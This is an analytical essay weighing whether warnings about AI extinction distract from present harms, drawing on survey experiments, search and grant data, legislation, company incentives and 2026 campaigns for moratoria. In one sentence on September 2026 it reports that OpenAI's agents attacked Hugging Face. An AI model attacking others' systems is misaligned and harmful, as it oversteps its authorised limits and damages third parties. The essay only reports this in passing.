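*Nature* made the claim in an editorial that June, under a headline calling for an end to talk of tomorrow's AI doomsday. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the editorial's two main complaints. The first is that talk of doomsday feeds a race between nations, which brings technology companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. The second is that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute had written in May that a focus on imagined long-term risks "does a disservice" to people whom AI already affects. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential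 Risk*, an essay in *Noema*, attributed the distraction to the limited attention of people and institutions.

These complaints contain at least five different claims, and evidence about one may tell us little about the others.

| What talk of superintelligence supposedly reduces | What would support the claim |
|---|---|
| Public concern | People who hear about extinction worry less about present harms |
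| Media space | Present harms and the people who study them get less coverage |
| Research money | Funders move grants away from work on present harms |
| Lawmakers' time | Legislatures drop or delay bills on present harms |
| Pressure on companies | Companies promote distant risks and escape rules as a result |

Most of them also depend on a comparison with something nobody can observe. If T is the total attention that people give to AI and s is the share that goes to present harms, then present harms get

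H = s × T

The same figures for attention can fit a large distraction from present harms or none, depending on how much new attention the warnings about superintelligence attracted. Suppose total attention, T, was 100 units before ChatGPT, with 60 per cent going to present harms, and 300 units afterwards, with 40 per cent going to them. Attention to present harms has doubled, from 60 units to 120. A critic can answer that it would have reached 180 if the share had stayed at 60 per cent. But if the warnings drew in half of the new attention, T would have been only 200 without them, and 60 per cent of that is also 120.

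### What five headlines did to public concern

An experiment avoids this problem for individuals, because it includes people who never saw the warnings. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three such experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants from the online panel Prolific, balanced for gender and political ideology. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third, and nobody took part in more than one.

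Participants in the three main groups read five headlines with their opening lines, about either AI's existential threats, its immediate dangers, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

The participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, they rated AI's capability of causing each one, but the question mixed capability with likelihood because it was about how likely AI was to cause a problem "or be capable of causing" it. In the second study, they therefore rated separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The third study used all three measures.

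The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If the distraction claim is right, they should also have lowered the ratings of immediate harms. The table shows the effect on those ratings. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if this probability is below 0.05.

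| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

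Six of the seven changes run against the distraction claim, though only the first is statistically significant. The best evidence for distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in perceived impact, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so without the correction for multiple tests they could expect three or four false positives. When they asked about impact again in the third study, the fall did not reappear. The uncorrected P value they report implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way in that study, so its result is hard to reconcile with a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale.

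Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones but gave both about the same score for impact. This is odd for anyone who took existential risk to mean that everyone dies. Some may have given extinction a lower impact score because they didn't believe it would happen, in which case headlines about it couldn't distract them much.

Reading five headlines once is also very different from following months of coverage, and a survey taken right afterwards cannot detect a change that builds up slowly. Participants can rate both kinds of risk ten out of ten, whereas an editor has to choose which one goes at the top of the front page. However, Hoes and Gilardi had people rank risks in the first two studies, and they report that immediate harms stayed at the top.

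Hoes said in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but says it leaves open the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

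### Search results, grants and bills

At the end of 2023, Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance, looked for signs of distraction in institutions by comparing laws, Google searches, Twitter followers and grants before and after the two letters. He disclosed that he was closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics. Swoboda and colleagues rely on his results.

After the burst of publicity about extinction, people searched for the best-known researchers and organisations working on present harms about as often as before, or more often. Grunewald then used a statistical model to separate interest in existential risk from interest in AI generally. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright. Most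 of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The fall for copyright is weak evidence of distraction, since people look up copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI. The model's other results are weak evidence too, because it assumes that nothing else drove both kinds of search.

Several critics, including the linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots," gained followers faster while extinction was in the news. This may be because journalists covering a warning want someone to dispute it.

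The Ford and MacArthur foundations kept funding work on present harms, and in November 2023 ten American philanthropies pledged more than $200 million to such work, without saying over how long. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. The British government's AI Safety Summit gave the distraction claim more support. Three of its four round tables on risk were about subjects linked to extinction, and one covered democracy, rights and fairness together. The organisers said other international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle present harms.

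Grunewald called each piece of his evidence weak on its own. Together, the pieces make it unlikely that work on present harms collapsed in 2023. They can't rule out that this work would have grown faster without the talk of superintelligence, and eight months is too short for most funders and parliaments to change course.

Later examples also suggest that concern about extinction has not made legislatures give up on present harms, though they are too few to be a survey of legislation. Swoboda and colleagues note that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. One reason he gave was that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. In Britain, a House of Lords committee concluded that apocalyptic warnings were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers,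 according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

September 2026 was a harder test, because extinction was in the news far more. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, wrote that safety fears had "completely hijacked" public and policy debate that month, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Sinha estimates that something similar has happened at least once a year since the 2023 letter. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Bender complains about whom the news treats as an expert, saying that interviewers met industry insiders with amazement while critics were ignored or had to play the sceptic.

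These complaints are about how prominent superintelligence became, and they are hard to deny for anyone who watched the news that month. To show that present harms got less coverage, someone would have to count stories on a topic such as biased hiring software before and after Coxon resigned.

While extinction filled the headlines, the effects of data centres on electricity prices, water use and air pollution had clearly become election issues. A Quinnipiac poll of 29 September found that 85 per cent of Democrats, 76 per cent of independents and 55 per cent of Republicans opposed new data centres in their communities. Common Dreams' *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*, an opinion piece by campaigners who chose their facts to persuade, reports the poll and adds that more than 500 organisations had called for a national halt to building data centres. New York's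 governor announced a one-year moratorium.

However, voters notice their electricity bills, while most never see the workers who label data or the people whom an algorithm wrongly refuses a benefit. If talk of superintelligence distracts from present harms, it might distract mainly from harms to people with little power. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes the related complaint that neither the utopia-or-extinction debate nor the usual list of immediate harms describes what AI may do in poorer countries. It mentions misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate chatbots.

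AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates how automated systems affect people, argues that long-term risks attract "outsized resources". Its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), cites $336 million that Coefficient Giving had directed to AI safety. That is more than the ten philanthropies promised for present harms. But whether this funding distracts from those harms depends on where the money would otherwise have gone. Coefficient Giving also funds global health, so its AI safety grants may have taken more money from work on malaria than from research on biased algorithms.

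### Do companies gain from talk of extinction?

The last of the five claims is about motive as well as effect. Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach made it in Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (2022), before either letter appeared. They ask readers to imagine a billionaire whose technology does some harm now and might wipe out humanity later. Regulating the present harm would cut into profits, so the billionaire pays to promote thinkers who worry about the distant future. The public then puts up with the smaller threats because it believes somebody is dealing with the really big one.

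Kaspersen and Wallach say it is no coincidence that the same billionaires fund AI companies and institutes that study existential risk. Peter Thiel, for example, funded both MIRI and DeepMind. But we can't infer the donors' motives from this overlap, and MIRI later demanded a worldwide ban on the companies' main goal. Kaspersen and Wallach also say that research on harmful uses of today's AI is hard "if not impossible" to fund, but the grants from Ford and MacArthur contradict this.

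Loi and colleagues explain why a distant risk might suit a company whatever its intentions. If AI stays under control, profits continue, and if it escapes control and kills everyone, profits no longer matter, so the risk doesn't upset investors in the meantime. The argument works for warnings that lead only to research, but not for warnings that lead to something like a six-month ban on training new models, which would upset investors a great deal.

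Swoboda and colleagues doubt that companies would use talk of extinction as a distraction, because a company that tells people its product may kill them is likely to get more regulation. Tobacco and energy companies played down the dangers of their products. In 2024, whistleblowers complained to the American securities regulator that OpenAI used restrictive agreements that could keep staff from reporting safety concerns to the authorities. OpenAI would have had little reason to do this if such concerns were good for business. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed the bill that Newsom vetoed, although a company using extinction as a distraction should have been glad to see lawmakers spend time on it.

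Companies can use the distraction claim too. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems with AI deserved full attention and was sceptical about futuristic predictions. At the time, Meta was developing large models that rules about future risks would have affected. A company that faces rules about both present harms and future risks has a reason to draw attention away from whichever rules are closer to becoming law.

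There is better evidence that extinction talk gives executives influence. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* describes how companies that promise extraordinary machines become indispensable advisers on how to govern them, and so help choose which risks get attention. The White House meeting of chief executives in September 2026 fits this description, since it ended in voluntary promises. But executives of large industries get such invitations anyway, and an administration opposed to regulation might have asked only for voluntary promises even if the companies had never mentioned extinction. Still, the critics are right that the leading companies have a stronger claim to a seat at a meeting about superintelligence than at one about biased hiring.

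Warnings meant to divert regulators can also be used in court against the executives who give them. In November 2026 four advocacy groups, among them Public Citizen and the children's safety group Heat Initiative, asked a court in San Francisco to stop the leading American AI companies from developing and releasing new models. The plaintiffs may lose, but their complaint quotes the companies' own executives and employees on catastrophic risk, according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*. Heat Initiative's head also pointed to chatbots that had pushed children towards suicide and to AI tools that turn ordinary photographs of children into sexual abuse material.

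### What the argument has to assume

Swoboda and colleagues set the distraction argument out formally. They write its first premise as a list of four effects of talk about existential risk:

1. Hype and investment in AI increase.
2. Technology executives dominate public discussion of policy and call for self-regulation.
3. AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
4. Political leaders concentrate on laws about possible future AI.

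The second premise is that if these effects occur, the talk distracts from real harms. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported but accept that some distraction is possible. For example, someone worried about extinction might see no use in removing bias and abuse from training data, even though it might seem urgent to someone worried about present harms.

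They dismiss the effect on investment too quickly, saying there is no evidence that extinction talk increased it and crediting the boom to ChatGPT. They are probably right about the cause of the boom, but people worried about superintelligence helped start the leading AI companies, so without that worry ChatGPT might have come later or from somebody else. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter that started the dispute. That is a reason to check the examples carefully, though it doesn't weaken the reasoning.

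Their main objection is that the argument treats attention and resources as fixed, so that one cause can gain only if another loses. Some are nearly fixed, such as a parliament's debating time or the number of guests on a news programme, but others grow. A regulator set up to inspect powerful AI models can hire people to test whether the models discriminate as well as whether they help users make bioweapons, and rules on audits or legal liability can help with both.

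Even if the total amount of attention is fixed, diverting it from present harms is a mistake only if they deserve it more. Swoboda and colleagues' version of the argument doesn't include that premise. The Noema article supplies one by arguing that our foremost concern should be massive suffering of a kind we know is possible with technology that exists or soon will. That rule is sensible when the less certain danger is also fairly small. *Nature and the machines*, a reply to the editorial, objects that *Nature* never considered the consequences of being wrong. *Big bang, low bar* discusses the same editorial as a case of public risk assessment. If someone puts the chance that AI kills everyone at one in a thousand, the expected loss is eight million of the people now alive. Even without counting future generations or simulated minds, that is more than the death toll of most wars.

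But where to spend the next hour or million dollars depends on how much the effort would achieve as well as on the expected loss. People know far more about auditing a hiring system than about controlling a superintelligence. The critics would have a stronger case if they argued from this difference instead of claiming that talk of superintelligence distracts from present harms.

Loi and colleagues object to the calculation itself. They say AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously and cares about future people, but they reject an exclusive focus on general AI and superintelligence. In their view, expert surveys yield personal judgements about an unprecedented event, and multiplying these by enormous populations makes a guess look like a measurement. The method also favours whatever is easy to count. Dignity and justice don't add up across people as lives do, so the calculation leaves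 them out. Human rights violations could weaken democracies, which might then fail to cooperate against a global threat, but this possibility gets little attention because it is hard to model. Loi and colleagues admit that showing how common this bias is would require empirical research.

They say near-term and long-term work could inform each other, but not while one side uses a method that lets the far future override everything else. That fairly describes strong longtermism if people accept whatever expected value implies, but not most of those who spoke up in 2026. Coxon warned about this decade, and people can object to dying soon without a theory about distant generations.

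AlgorithmWatch's own work is an example of what Loi and colleagues want instead. The organisation develops methods for assessing how a system affects people's fundamental rights. It also tested chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation in Germany and Switzerland, and found that they failed to recognise and protect regional candidates. These problems don't involve superintelligence, and somebody has to work on them whatever happens later.

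### Joint campaigns and remaining quarrels

Some researchers have rejected the idea that work on present harms competes with work on existential risk. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from today's AI can make other existential risks worse, even if nobody builds a superintelligence. Writing from an AI safety perspective, Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (*Time*, August 2023) that fixing current problems could help prevent extinction.

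Campaigners took longer to join forces. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Its preamble listed the loss of jobs, civil liberties and dignity alongside human extinction, and its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel prize-winning computer scientist, and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist.

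In November 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argued in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction had failed to produce lasting public action. They said this was because people avoid thinking about death, have a poor intuition for exponential growth, and saw nothing in the story that touched their own lives. If they were right, extinction campaigns could hardly have drawn many activists away from other causes before 2026.

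By November 2026 campaigners were making the two sets of demands together. Senator Bernie Sanders called in a single statement for a national moratorium on data centres, a pause in advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, Common Dreams reported. In September he and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI until federal safety rules exist, and set up a cabinet-level agency. Protesters in London held a March Against AI Extinction. Schlosberg and Jones (2026) wrote in *It’s Time to Slam the Brakes on Advanced AI* that advanced AI threatened the economy, democracy and the planet. They were writing for Food & Water Watch, the environmental group that had started the campaign against data centres. More than 60 organisations and experts have called for a global moratorium on the most advanced AI (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+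 civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*).

Fear of extinction seems to have brought these campaigners allies for older causes. A halt to data centres would slow the training of more powerful models and also spare local water and electricity. The alliance could still break up, because people afraid of superintelligence have little reason to oppose a data centre that only runs customer-service chatbots, while residents of a town short of water would object whatever the computers were doing. If SpaceX moved data centres into orbit, that would satisfy many of the neighbours but not the people afraid of extinction.

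Others refuse to join because they think the danger is imaginary. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein answered the November warnings by saying that "there is no risk superintelligence is coming" and that the people to fear are the "technofascists" who control the software. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor reject any picture of AI as a separate species, whether hopeful or frightening. People who hold such views consider time spent on superintelligence wasted, even if it takes nothing away from work on present harms. Most of the quarrel about distraction is really about whether the danger is real, because anyone who came to see extinction as a serious possibility would stop calling it a distraction.

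### Extinction warnings and the cosmic scenario

Critics who say that talk of superintelligence distracts from present harms often describe the cosmic future. The "Stochastic Parrots" reply associated the 2023 letter with people who hope to colonise space and create trillions of digital people. Kaspersen and Wallach quote Torres's remark that a focus on digital people in the far future can only divert attention from the problems of actual human beings. Salon's *Are we in the AI end times?* (2026) asks what the winner of the AI race is supposed to get, and suggests armies of self-replicating drones or a utopia that reaches Type II on the Kardashev scale. The writer calls both fantasies, but thinks the drones are much less far-fetched.

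Nearly all the evidence is about something narrower than converting the solar system into computers. Hoes and Gilardi describe their headlines as about catastrophic risk, and their article doesn't mention planets, Dyson swarms or simulated people. Grunewald measured interest in existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues treat existential risk as the risk of human extinction because most of the public debate is about that. None of this is evidence of how people respond to the idea of turning Mercury into solar collectors.

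People might respond less to the conversion of the planets than to extinction, since most people care more about a danger to everyone they know than about what somebody does with a distant planet. Their response might also depend on whether the scenario is hopeful or frightening. People who expect machines to bring limitless energy could come to accept pollution from data centres, whereas people who fear the machines have a reason to want fewer data centres. Researchers could test this by adding to Hoes and Gilardi's design a group that reads about a Dyson swarm, and by having all participants divide a fixed sum between causes.

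The cosmic scenario probably affects a small number of donors and founders most. The Earth-only case for giving to AI safety depends on Greaves and MacAskill's guess about what the money achieves. A donor who doubts the guess and gives anyway may be relying on the cosmic numbers. In that case the scenario moves money away from people who need it now, though the money would probably have gone to global health rather than to reducing the harms of AI.

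The FCC's decision on Starmind is the closest thing to a real test of whether talk of cosmic ambitions distracts the public and regulators from present harms. Objectors still raised debris, light pollution and damage to the atmosphere, despite SpaceX's talk of a Kardashev II civilisation. The FCC did decline to carry out an environmental review, but on legal grounds that would apply equally to a million satellites that only relayed television.
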